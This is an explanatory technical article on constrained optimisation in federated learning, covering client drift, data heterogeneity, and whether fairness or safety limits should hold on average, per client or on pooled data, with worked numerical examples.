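# Constrained optimisation in federated learning when clients hold different data

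## What is a constrained federated learning problem?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with separate clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends out the current model, the clients improve it on their own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the useful data include everything people type, even passwords. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, contrasts this "cross-device" setting, with millions of phones that may each take part only once, with the "cross-silo" setting, in which a handful of organisations such as hospitals train together because regulation or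 business interest stops them from pooling their records.

In standard federated learning, the only aim is to minimise the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. A constrained problem adds a limit that the model must also meet. For example, a diagnostic model may have to keep missed cancers below some level, or a robot's controller may have to keep unsafe moves below a set limit.

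### One round of federated averaging

Most federated methods build on federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed. In *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, Patel (2025) uses its other name, Local SGD, and calls it arguably the field's most popular optimisation algorithm. We write w for the model (the full list of its adjustable numbers), n for the number of clients, and f_i(w) for the average loss of w on client i's data. One round runs as follows.

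1. The server picks m of the n clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client copies the model and takes E gradient steps on its own data, w_i ← w_i − η∇f_i(w_i). The gradient ∇f_i points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step against it lowers the loss; η sets the length of the step. In practice the client estimates the gradient from a small random batch of its examples.
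3. Each chosen client uploads its new model w_i.
4. The server replaces the old model with a weighted average of the uploads, each weighted by the number of examples that the client holds.

Training repeats this for T rounds. If E = 1, every client takes part and each uses all of its data, the procedure is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted average loss. Larger values of E save communication, which on phones costs far more than computation, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent. (Their own E counts passes over the local data. Twenty passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 make 240 steps.)

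Partial participation means that m is smaller than n. Theory usually assumes that the server draws clients uniformly at random. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do so in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, and also assume that the other clients sit idle. However, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, points out that real phones tend to train at night, while charging and on free wi-fi, so the pool of available clients moves around the globe with the time of day.

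### How clients' data differ

If every client held a random sample from one common pool, the functions f_i would be nearly the same. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). Client data are rarely IID, and data that aren't are usually called heterogeneous or non-IID.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classifies the differences between clients' data by which part of the distribution varies. Under label skew, clients hold different mixes of labels. For example, photographs of kangaroos come almost entirely from Australia and zoos. Under feature skew, the inputs differ but the link between input and label is the same, as when two people write the same word with a different slant. Clients can also hold very unequal amounts of data. The same label can cover inputs that look different on different clients, such as parked cars with and without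 snow in winter. Finally, the same input can need different labels on different clients, because people disagree about, say, the sentiment of a sentence. This last case is the hardest for a shared model, since no single rule from inputs to labels can be right for people who disagree.

Few public datasets are divided among real clients, so researchers split ordinary datasets among simulated ones. The standard method comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each client, they draw a list of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A parameter α controls how much the proportions vary between clients, from a single class each as α approaches zero to the overall mix as α grows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images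 in ten classes, they gave 100 clients 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for training on all the data in one place. Adding momentum to the server's update, so that it accumulates past updates, raised accuracy to 76.9%.

There is no agreed scale for α. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats 0.5 as severe, while other experiments go down to 0.1. Many ways of simulating label skew also leave clients with unequal amounts of data. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, found that 60.3% of the label-skew papers it reviewed did not mention this.

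A more serious problem is that a Dirichlet split makes the inputs differ very little between clients. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) compared a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 with a split that groups images by visual similarity, using ten clients and the Tiny-ImageNet photographs. The two splits separated the clients' labels to a similar degree (0.57 against 0.66 on a standard divergence measure), but the visual split scored almost eighteen times higher on a measure of distance between the clients' images. A method that does well at α = 0.1 has therefore been shown to cope with label skew, but has barely been tested on feature skew.

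When clients hold different data, each client's E local steps move it towards the model that best suits its own data. This movement is called client drift. For example, if a model has a single parameter w and two clients have losses f_1(w) = w² and f_2(w) = 9(w − 1)², the average loss is lowest at w = 0.9, because the second client's loss is much steeper. With many local steps, though, the first client reaches 0 and the second reaches 1, so the server's average is 0.5 in every round. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, proved that drift slows federated averaging even when all clients take part and compute exact gradients, so involving more clients or computing cleaner gradients will not remove it. Drift can also move a model past a limit, which a later section covers.

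### The constrained problem and its vocabulary

The general problem, in the form used by Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, is

minimise F(w) = (1/n) Σ f_i(w)  subject to  G(w) ≤ 0.

The sum weights all n clients equally. G is the constraint function. For example, the requirement that a loss be at most r can be written as G(w) ≤ 0, where G(w) is the loss minus r. Upadhyay and colleagues mostly take G to be the average of client functions g_i, but a problem can also require every client to meet its own limit, or compute the constraint on the pooled data.

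A model is feasible if G(w) ≤ 0, and the feasible set contains all such models. The violation is the amount by which G(w) exceeds zero. Algorithms work with noisy numbers and finite time, so they accept a small violation, up to a tolerance ε, before they act on the constraint. The usual target is an ε-solution, which is a model whose loss is at most ε above that of the best feasible model w⋆ and whose violation is at most ε. The definition limits the violation as well as the loss because an infeasible model can easily have a lower loss than w⋆.

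Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, bound the loss gap and the constraint violation in expectation. These bounds average over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do much worse. Upadhyay and colleagues give bounds that hold with high probability for a single run. Such bounds are more useful for a safety limit because people deploy one trained model, not an average over many trainings.

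Most of the theory assumes convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so a descent method can't get stuck in a worse one. If G is convex, every point on the straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. A convex function has no gradient at a kink, so methods use a subgradient there instead. A subgradient is the slope of any line (or plane) that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For example, any slope between −1 and 1 is a subgradient of |w| at zero. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so the proofs often don't cover experiments with them.

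The textbook way to respect a limit is projection: after each step, move to the nearest point of the feasible set. For a simple set this costs almost nothing. If w must have length at most R, and a step has made it longer, the server shrinks it to length R and needs no data to do so. For a functional constraint, one whose value depends on data, finding the nearest feasible model means solving a second optimisation problem:

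minimise ‖v − w‖²  over all v with  G(v) ≤ 0.

Lan and Zhou call this step "computationally prohibitive" even on a single machine when G is an expectation over random data. It is harder still when the data are spread over clients. In *Federated Learning with Convex Global and Local Constraints*, He, Peng and Sun (2023) note that the constraint couples the clients' private data, so merely evaluating it requires communication. A projection that tried fifty candidate models would add fifty exchanges with the clients to every training step. Under partial participation, these exchanges would give only estimates of G(v), since most clients would be absent. A client cannot compute the projection alone either, because it knows only its own g_i.

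Many methods combine the loss and the constraint into one function, the Lagrangian F(w) + λG(w), where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the weight on G. In a well-behaved convex problem, the constrained optimum w⋆ also minimises the Lagrangian for some value of λ. That value is the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall if the limit were loosened slightly, and it is zero when the limit does not bind.

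"Well-behaved" usually means Slater's condition: some model v meets the limit with room to spare, G(v) ≤ −s for some s > 0. The condition also keeps the multiplier from growing without bound. At the right λ the product λG(w⋆) is zero, and w⋆ minimises the Lagrangian, so

F(w⋆) ≤ F(v) + λG(v) ≤ F(v) − λs,  and hence  λ ≤ (F(v) − F(w⋆)) / s.

If the best available margin s is very small, the multiplier may have to be very large, and an algorithm may take a long time to find it. Clients whose data favour opposing changes to the model can shrink that margin or leave no feasible model.

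### Three recurring tasks

Three test problems come up again and again in this literature, and Upadhyay and colleagues use all of them.

Neyman-Pearson classification suits cases where one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as missing a disease. The model minimises its loss on class 0 (the healthy) while its loss on class 1 (the ill) stays below r:

f_i(w) = average of φ(w; x, 0) over client i's class-0 examples,

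g_i(w) = average of φ(w; x, 1) over client i's class-1 examples, minus r.

Here φ is the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, so the limit constrains the error rate only indirectly. A linear classifier with the usual cut-off misses a class-1 example only when its loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 therefore means that the model misses at most about 7% of the class-1 training examples. Upadhyay and colleagues used a limit of 0.05 on a breast cancer dataset of 569 cases, split over 20 clients. They gave every client the same number of cases and the same class ratio, so the experiment tests partial participation much more than heterogeneity.

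A demographic parity limit caps the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. With π(x; w) for the model's predicted probability of a positive outcome, the constraint is

G(w) = | average of π(x; w) over group p − average of π(x; w) over group u | − δ,

where p and u are the protected and unprotected groups and δ is the largest gap allowed. Averaging probabilities in place of yes-or-no decisions gives the function useful gradients, but the gap in actual decisions can differ. Because of the absolute value, G is not the average of the clients' own gaps, and the server has to combine the group averages first and take the difference afterwards. The usual data are the Adult census records, which Upadhyay and colleagues split over ten clients with α = 2, a fairly mild skew. Not every "fairness constraint" is this one. He and colleagues cap the difference in loss between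 two groups, and a model can be equally accurate for both while giving one of them far more positive predictions.

The third task comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting. In a constrained Markov decision process, a policy with parameters w observes a state s_h at each time step h and picks an action a_h; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward r and a cost c. Client i has a cost budget d_i:

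f_i(w) = −E[ Σ γ^h r(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) ],

g_i(w) = E[ Σ γ^h c(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1}) ] − d_i.

E[·] is the expected value over episodes, and γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less when it is below 1. In the version Upadhyay and colleagues ran, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone or with the pole tilted by more than 6 degrees. They set γ = 1, so the cost is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. This task is different because the policy produces its own data. Each update to w changes which states the clients visit, so the differences between clients shift during training.

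### Other meanings of "constraint"

Papers on federated learning use the word "constraint" for at least three other things. One is the consensus condition, where some authors give each client its own copy w_i of the model and require w_1 = w_2 = … = w_n. This restates the ordinary problem without restricting how the model behaves. Projection is easy here because the nearest set of identical copies is their average, which a server already computes when it averages models.

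A constraint can also restrict w to a simple set, such as a ball of fixed radius. This limits the model's parameters directly and can be checked without data. Such a set often appears alongside a functional constraint, because many proofs require w to stay in a bounded region.

Some constraints limit the load that training puts on devices. *CAFL-L*, a method for training language models on small devices, enforces limits on energy, communication, memory and heat by adjusting settings such as the number of local steps and the batch size. It used 20% less memory and 95% less communication than federated averaging. Its equations resemble those for a fairness or safety limit because it uses multipliers, but its limits apply to the training load, so a model can meet all of them and still treat two groups unequally or act unsafely.

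## Must the limit hold on average, for every client or for the pooled data?

When several clients share a model, the condition G(w) ≤ 0 can apply to the average across clients, to every client individually or to the pooled data, and this choice can change which model is best.

Under the average constraint, the mean of the clients' own values must be at most zero: (1/n) Σ g_i(w) ≤ 0. Upadhyay and colleagues use this form. Under the every-client constraint, each g_i(w) must be at most zero, or equivalently max_i g_i(w) ≤ 0. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, use this form and, to match it, minimise the largest client loss instead of the average. Under the pooled constraint, G is the constraint value computed on all the clients' examples combined.

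A model that meets the constraint at every client also meets it on average, because numbers that are all at most zero have a mean of at most zero. Meeting it on average still allows a large violation at one client. Suppose 20 clients must meet, on average, the limit of 0.05 that Upadhyay and colleagues set on the loss over cancer cases. Losses cannot be negative, so if 19 clients have losses close to zero, the last client's loss can be close to 20 × 0.05 = 1. A linear classifier misses a case when the loss on that case reaches 0.69, so the model could miss every cancer at that client.

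For a limit on a loss, the pooled constraint is also an average, but a weighted one. Suppose one hospital has 900 ill patients with an average loss of 0.02, and another has 100 with an average loss of 0.20. The pooled loss is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, which meets a limit of 0.05. The unweighted mean of the two hospitals' losses is 0.11, which doesn't. The two averages are equal only if the hospitals have equal numbers of ill patients or equal losses.

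He and colleagues rewrite a constraint of the form Σ g_i(w) ≤ 0 in a way that makes the relation to the every-client constraint easy to see. They give each client an allowance s_i and require

g_i(w) ≤ s_i for every client,  with  Σ s_i ≤ 0.

If every allowance is zero, every client must meet its limit. Otherwise, one client can exceed its limit as long as others stay below theirs by at least as much in total. An average constraint is therefore an every-client constraint with tradeable allowances, and the choice between them depends on whether such trades are acceptable.

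The terms vary between papers. Work on fairness usually calls a limit on the pooled data "global fairness" and a limit on every client "local fairness". In work by He and colleagues, a "global constraint" is instead a limit on data that only the server holds.

### Two clients with opposite constraints

Suppose that the model is a single number w and that both clients have the same loss, (w − 3)². Their constraints are

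g_1(w) = w − 1  and  g_2(w) = −w − 1.

Client 1's limit is w ≤ 1 and client 2's is w ≥ −1. The average constraint is ((w − 1) + (−w − 1))/2 = −1 for every w, so it rules nothing out, and the best model is w = 3, with a loss of zero. There, g_1 = 2 and g_2 = −4, so client 1 is over its limit by 2 while client 2 is within its limit by 4.

The every-client constraint allows only values between −1 and 1. The best of these is w = 1, with a loss of 4.

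The pooled answer depends on how much data each client has. If each g_i is an average over client i's examples and client 1 holds 90% of all examples, the pooled constraint is 0.9(w − 1) + 0.1(−w − 1) = 0.8w − 1 ≤ 0. The best model is then w = 1.25.

| Reading | What it requires | Best w | Loss | Client 1's violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 ≤ 0, always true | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Pooled, client 1 holding 90% of the data | w ≤ 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.06 | 0.25 |
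| Every client | −1 ≤ w ≤ 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If client 1 held less than two thirds of the data, the pooled constraint would allow w = 3 as well.

The clients here have the same loss and differ only in their constraints, whose slopes are opposite and cancel in the average. The average constraint is −1 at every w, so even measuring it exactly would not help, and the server has to evaluate g_1 separately. At w = 1 the loss falls at a rate of 4 as w rises, so the multiplier on client 1's constraint is 4, and relaxing that client's limit by 0.1 would lower the loss by almost 0.4.

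### Why demographic parity needs the pooled data

The pooled value of a loss is some weighted average of the clients' values, but the pooled demographic parity gap need not be a weighted average of the clients' gaps.

Suppose that client A accepts 80% of applicants from both groups and client B accepts 20% from both. A single shared model can behave like this if A's applicants have, say, higher incomes. Each local gap is zero, so both the average and the every-client constraint hold. Now suppose that 90 of the 100 members of group p applied at A, and 90 of the 100 members of group u applied at B. The pooled acceptance rates are

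group p: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%,

group u: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

The pooled gap is 48 percentage points. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a college that has two departments, where most women apply to the one that rejects most applicants. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

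The pooled data can also meet the limit when no single client does. Suppose client A accepts 70% of group p and 30% of group u, client B accepts 30% of p and 70% of u, and half of each group applies at each client. Both pooled rates are 50%, so the pooled gap is zero, yet each client has a gap of 40 points. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three clients and a classifier that is equally accurate for men and women overall but not at any single client.

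A short identity accounts for both cases. Write a_i and b_i for client i's acceptance rates for groups p and u, and P_i and U_i for the share of each group's members who are at client i. Then

pooled rate for p − pooled rate for u = Σ P_i (a_i − b_i) + Σ (P_i − U_i) b_i.

The first sum is a weighted average of the signed local gaps. Large gaps with opposite signs can cancel and make it zero, as in the 70/30 example. The second sum depends on how the groups are distributed across clients. It is non-zero when one group is concentrated at clients with high acceptance rates. In the college example, it accounts for the whole 48-point gap.

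The average constraint also depends on whether clients report signed or absolute gaps. Signed gaps of +40 and −40 average to zero, so the server detects no violation, whereas their absolute values average to 40. Neither average detects the college's gap, because every local gap there is zero. Wang and colleagues proved that no fixed weighting of the local gaps can give the pooled gap, and that the pooled gap can be arbitrarily close to 100 points even when every local gap is zero.

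The server can still compute the pooled gap without seeing anyone's records. Each client sends only four counts, which are the number of members in each of the two groups and the number the model accepts from each. The server adds up each count across clients, then divides. Equivalently, the signed pooled gap is a sum of client terms, provided that each client divides its acceptances by the group's size across all clients rather than its own share. Meerza and colleagues object that such counts are themselves sensitive, which matters for the training methods in a later section.

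### When local fairness limits the pooled gap

Many training methods reduce each client's own gap and hope that the pooled gap will follow. Wang and colleagues worked out when this is justified. If every local gap is at most δ, then the pooled gap is at most δ + β, where in the notation above

β = max_i | P_i / U_i − 1 |.

The proof bounds each sum in the identity. The first is a weighted average of local gaps, which can't exceed the largest gap, so it is at most δ. The second equals Σ U_i (P_i/U_i − 1) b_i, which is at most β because the U_i add up to one and acceptance rates are at most one.

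If client A has 52% of group p and 50% of group u, and B has the rest, then β = 0.04, and local gaps of 3 points guarantee a pooled gap of at most 7. In the college, though, P_A/U_A = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so β = 8 and the bound on the gap is 800 percentage points, which is useless. The second sum in the identity is at most half of Σ |P_i − U_i|, which gives a tighter bound. This half-sum is 2 points in the first case and 80 in the college, where the true figure is 48.

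The result holds for any model, however the clients trained it. But it assumes two groups, a yes-or-no prediction, and at least one member of group u at every client, since otherwise β involves a division by zero. The metric must also be what Wang and colleagues call "proper", meaning that its denominators do not depend on the model. Demographic parity qualifies because the number of people in each group is fixed. So does equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among people who deserve a positive decision. Calibration, which measures how often a positive prediction is right in each group, does not qualify, because the model determines how many positive predictions there are.

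The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because individual clients can have large gaps even when β and the pooled gap are small. In the 70/30 example, both groups are spread evenly over the clients, so β = 0. The pooled gap is also zero, but each client has a gap of 40 points. A small β shows only that the groups are distributed similarly over the clients, and a pooled limit can replace local checks only if the clients' data are alike.

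Wang and colleagues also asked when the pooled gap is zero regardless of the clients' relative sizes. This requires both groups to have the same acceptance rate, and that rate to be the same at every client. The condition is strict, but it is relevant to any federation whose membership changes. If a large hospital joins, the pooled gap can change even if the model stays the same.

Experiments show that local fairness is a poor substitute for pooled fairness, and vice versa. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, compared a method designed for local fairness with one designed for pooled fairness, and each did much worse on the other's measure as the clients' data grew more different. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) examined 50 models drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that all perform nearly as well as the best one. On Dutch and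 American census-type data, the spread in demographic disparity and accuracy across these models differed from client to client. A server that picks among them by overall performance alone therefore affects local fairness without measuring it.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, separate disparity that both readings detect from disparity that only one detects. They measure disparity by mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity reveals about another. Let Z be a person's group, Ŷ the model's prediction and S the client. Pooled disparity, I(Z; Ŷ), is the information the prediction gives about the person's group, and it is zero exactly when the pooled acceptance rates are equal across groups. Local disparity, I(Z; Ŷ | S), is the information the prediction gives about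 the group once the client is known. It is zero exactly when every local gap is zero.

Each then splits into two non-negative parts:

pooled disparity = unique + redundant,

local disparity = unique + masked.

Unique disparity is information about the group Z that the prediction Ŷ carries and the client's identity S does not. Redundant disparity is information about Z that both carry. Masked disparity is information about Z that appears only when Ŷ and S are considered together. The unique part is the smallest value of I(Z; Ŷ | S) over all joint distributions of Z, Ŷ and S that keep the true distributions of the pairs (Z, Ŷ) and (Z, S). Subtracting it from the true I(Z; Ŷ) gives the redundant part, and subtracting it from the true I(Z; Ŷ | S) gives the masked part.

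Hamman and Dutta illustrate each part with two banks that use a shared model to approve loans.

| Disparity | Where the customers are | Whom the model approves | Pooled | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Men and women equally at both banks | All men, no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | First bank 90% women, second 90% men | Everyone at the second bank, nobody at the first | 0.53 bits | 0 |
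| Masked | Men and women equally at both banks | Men at the first bank, women at the second | 0 | 1 bit |

The college example is purely redundant, with about 0.17 bits.

Removing all local disparity therefore removes pooled disparity only if the redundant part is zero. One sufficient condition is that the client's identity is independent of the group, which is the case β = 0 again. Removing all pooled disparity likewise leaves the masked part in place. Hamman and Dutta also state that local disparity is always below pooled disparity if and only if the masked part is zero. The "only if" is too strong for a given model, because subtracting one equation from the other shows that local disparity is smaller whenever the masked part is smaller than the redundant part. This happens in several of their own experiments.

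Those experiments used models trained by federated averaging on the Adult census records, with gender as the group and two clients. When people were split between the clients at random, pooled and local disparity were both 0.0359 bits, all of it unique disparity. An inequality that links bits to acceptance rates shows that even a value this small allows a gap of up to about 25 percentage points between men and women. When most women were at one client and most men at the other, pooled disparity was 0.0431 bits and local disparity only 0.0014. In a third split, one client received mainly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other received the rest. Local disparity was then 0.1761 bits, against 0.0317 for the pooled data.

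They next added a penalty on each client's own parity gap. With the random split, both disparities fell to 0.0062 bits. With men and women at separate clients, pooled disparity rose from 0.0431 to 0.0626 and local disparity from 0.0014 to 0.0110. In the third split, the penalty roughly halved local disparity but raised pooled disparity from 0.0317 to 0.0418. These results show that a federation should find out which kind of disparity it has before choosing a penalty, but they come from one dataset and one simple penalty, so they don't show that local penalties generally increase disparity.

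Local disparity, I(Z; Ŷ | S), is an average over clients, weighted by their size. Limiting it therefore guarantees the same limit for every client only when the limit is zero. A small positive limit is in effect a constraint on the average, so a small client can still have a large disparity. For example, a client with 1% of the data and the worst possible disparity, 1 bit, adds only 0.01 bits to the total.

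### How accurate can a model be under both limits?

Hamman and Dutta then ask what it costs to satisfy both readings together. Their answer is an optimisation over joint distributions Q of group, client, true label Y and prediction:

minimise the probability under Q that Ŷ ≠ Y,

subject to  I_Q(Z; Ŷ) ≤ ε_g  and  I_Q(Z; Ŷ | S) ≤ ε_l.

Q must match the real data in how often each combination of group, client and true label occurs, so only the predictions can vary. The error is linear in Q, and both information terms are convex once those proportions are fixed, so the problem is convex and a standard solver can find the global optimum. The server needs only the proportions, which it can compute from the clients' counts.

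On synthetic data with 90% of each group at its own client, no model with zero disparity both within each client and in the pooled data could be more than 64% accurate. Zero local disparity means that each client accepts both groups at the same rate. If there are two clients and the groups are concentrated at different ones, zero pooled disparity then means that the two clients' rates must also be equal. The model's accuracy is limited because it must accept everyone at the same rate, however much the true rates differ between groups and clients.

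These figures are ceilings, and real models may fall well short of them. The problem leaves out people's features, so with loose enough limits the optimum is to predict every label correctly. The predictions can also depend on the client and the group, which a single shared model may be unable or forbidden to use. For the Adult data, Hamman and Dutta narrowed the search to error rates achievable by adjusting the outputs of a trained classifier. This gives a more realistic ceiling, but only for adjustments to that classifier.

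Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, build the difficulty of the prediction task into the problem from the start. They use equalised odds, which they define as members of each class being equally likely to be classified correctly whichever group they are in. The unknowns are the rates of correct classification for each class, group and client. Accuracy and the fairness gaps are weighted sums of these rates, which must lie in a convex region determined by what the features make achievable. The pooled data has one limit and each client has its own, so averaging can't hide unfairness at a small client, as it can with Hamman and Dutta's measure.

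This calculation requires the true probability of each class given a person's features, group and client. Duan and colleagues instead use the scores of a model trained by federated averaging. The region of achievable rates also becomes exponentially harder to compute as the number of classes grows, so they replace it with a simpler shape and solve a linear programme. The optimal predictor treats people with the same features differently according to their client and group. A single rule that ignores both can only lose more accuracy to fairness than the calculation shows.

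### Which reading suits which purpose?

An average constraint makes sense when one client's surplus makes up for another's shortfall. For example, a company with a single maintenance budget for its fleet of delivery robots can reasonably limit the average wear per robot, because money saved on one robot pays for repairs to another. But Luo and colleagues point out that a robot that leaves its safe operating range can cause irreversible damage, which the other robots cannot undo by staying within theirs. Such cases call for the every-client constraint. A later section covers algorithms for it.

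Local deployment is another argument for applying the limit to every client. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) imposes fairness constraints on every client, and later papers cite it for the point that clients use the model locally. Meerza and colleagues give the example of hospitals that jointly train a brain tumour detector. If the model's errors disadvantage a group of patients at one hospital, those patients gain nothing from errors in their group's favour at another, even if the two balance out overall.

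The pooled constraint fits a duty that an organisation owes to a whole population, whichever branch serves each person. Often the organisation also has a duty to the people each branch serves. Duan and colleagues describe a hospital network that must by law be fair to all the people it serves and must also be fair within each hospital. In *FedFACT*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) add local limits to a pooled one because of local deployment and legal requirements. They give each client its own classifier to meet both limits.

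Sometimes the two duties conflict, and we can't choose between them by mathematics alone. The college can close its 48-point gap only by giving both departments the same acceptance rate or by favouring women in at least one. Whether it should do either depends on why the departments' rates differ and why men and women apply where they do. If one department simply has more places, a local limit may be all that fairness requires. If the college has kept the departments that women prefer small, a model that passes every local check helps to preserve the gap.

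The every-client constraint also has the practical weakness that it depends on the smallest clients. At a clinic with ten patients from group u, a single decision moves that group's acceptance rate by 10 points, so whether the clinic meets a 5-point limit can depend on one person. Pooling the data makes the estimate much steadier, but the estimate then no longer describes that clinic. Meeting the limit at every client that took part in training also doesn't guarantee that a client that joins later will meet it. This gap is serious when the clients are millions of phones and most of them never take part.

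## Why do differences between clients' data cause violations?

Even after a federation has agreed on a constraint, training can produce models that break it. On a single machine, the fix is to follow the constraint gradient downhill until the model satisfies the constraint again. This would also work in a federation if all clients held the same data and computed exact gradients, because every client would return the same model, averaging would change nothing, and any one client could report G(w) for all of them. When the data differ, the clients return different models and none of them can compute G(w) from its own data alone, so the same fix can fail.

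### Local steps can restore the wrong limit

Take two clients whose constraint functions are

g_1(w) = w² − 0.5  and  g_2(w) = 9(w − 1)² − 0.5.

Their average is G(w) = 5w² − 9w + 4, which is at most zero when w is between 0.8 and 1 and lowest at w = 0.9. Suppose the current model is w = 0.7, where G = 0.15. The server detects a violation and instructs both clients to lower the constraint, using steps with η = 0.05.

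With E = 1, client 1 moves to 0.63 and client 2 moves to 0.97. The average is 0.80, so one round brings the model back to the edge of the feasible set.

With E = 5, client 1 moves to 0.41 and client 2 reaches 1.00. Each model easily meets its own client's limit, with g_1 = −0.33 and g_2 = −0.50. But their average is 0.707, where G is still 0.137. Client 1 was already within its limit at the start, so its extra steps only cancelled client 2's progress.

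More rounds don't help much. The table gives the server's model if every round follows the constraint.

| Round | E = 1, η = 0.05 | E = 5, η = 0.05 | E = 5, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.709 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.709 | 0.824 |
| Eventually | 0.900 | 0.709 | 0.868 |

In the middle column the model never becomes feasible, although both clients take part in every round and compute exact gradients. It settles at a point where the two clients' movements cancel. For quadratic functions that point has a simple formula. Let v_i be the value of w that minimises g_i, and h_i the curvature of g_i (its second derivative, here 2 and 18). After E steps, client i has covered a fraction c_i = 1 − (1 − ηh_i)^E of the distance to v_i, so the movements cancel at

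w = Σ c_i v_i / Σ c_i.

If E = 1, then c_i = ηh_i, so each client's pull is proportional to its curvature and the formula gives the true minimiser of G. As E grows, every c_i approaches 1, so a client with a nearly flat constraint comes to pull as hard as one with a steep constraint. Patel derived closed forms for this resting point when clients' losses are quadratic, and showed that local steps in effect solve a reweighted version of the original problem.

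The formula also shows that if all clients have the same curvature, the weights c_i are equal for any E and the resting point is correct, however far apart the v_i are. Patel calls differences in curvature "second-order heterogeneity", and found that methods with local updates beat those without them only when this heterogeneity is small. If the constraints are linear, as in the earlier example with limits w ≤ 1 and w ≥ −1, their gradients never change, so E local steps equal one step E times as long. Clients that share a constraint function but have different budgets, g_i(w) = c(w) − d_i, have identical constraint gradients, so their constraint steps don't drift apart.

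Rounds that take gradient steps on the loss can cause violations in the same way. Suppose the clients' losses are w² and 9(w − 1)², as in the example of client drift, and the limit is w ≥ 0.8. The best model is w = 0.9, which meets the limit, so gradient descent on the pooled problem would reach it even if the constraint were ignored. Federated averaging with E = 5 and η = 0.05 settles at 0.709, which breaks the limit, so an algorithm that corrects this violation is correcting an error caused by its own local steps.

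A smaller step reduces the bias, as the last column of the table shows, but it also slows progress. Five steps of 0.01 add up to one step of 0.05, yet the model takes three rounds to become feasible, compared with one round when using a single step per round.

Another remedy is to correct each client's direction by subtracting the client's own gradient at the start of the round and adding the average of all clients' gradients at that same point. This is the idea behind SCAFFOLD. In the example, five corrected steps with η = 0.05 take the model from 0.7 to a feasible 0.96. The correction requires extra communication to compute the average constraint gradient, and a method that alternates between loss and constraint would need a separate correction for each.

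Local steps are therefore not harmful in themselves. Malinovskii proved that they can speed up training in ProxSkip, a method in which clients correct their gradients and only occasionally average their models. However, the federated form of ProxSkip handles only the consensus condition, and the proof doesn't establish whether corrected local steps would keep a model within a functional constraint during training.

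### Averaging feasible models can give an infeasible one

When G is convex, any average of feasible models is also feasible. This guarantee did not apply in the five-step example because client 1's model satisfied g_1 but had a G value of 1.13. The guarantee requires every client to enforce the same constraint, which is easy when the constraint caps the length of w but hard when it depends on everyone's data.

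If the feasible set isn't convex, averaging can break a limit that every client has respected. Suppose a sparsity limit allows a model only one non-zero parameter, and two clients return (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both models meet the limit, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has two non-zero parameters. If twenty clients each keep a different set of ten non-zero parameters, the average of their models can have 200.

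*Federated Composite Optimization* (Yuan, Zaheer and Reddi, 2020) named this effect the "curse of primal averaging". One of its examples is a classifier for brain scans, where there are few patients and very many measurements, and a sparse model shows experts which part of the brain matters. The paper uses a penalty on the sum of absolute values, λ‖w‖₁, rather than a hard cap on the number of parameters. This penalty is convex and tends to set parameters exactly to zero. A client handles it by soft thresholding: after a gradient step, it moves every parameter towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any smaller in magnitude than that amount.

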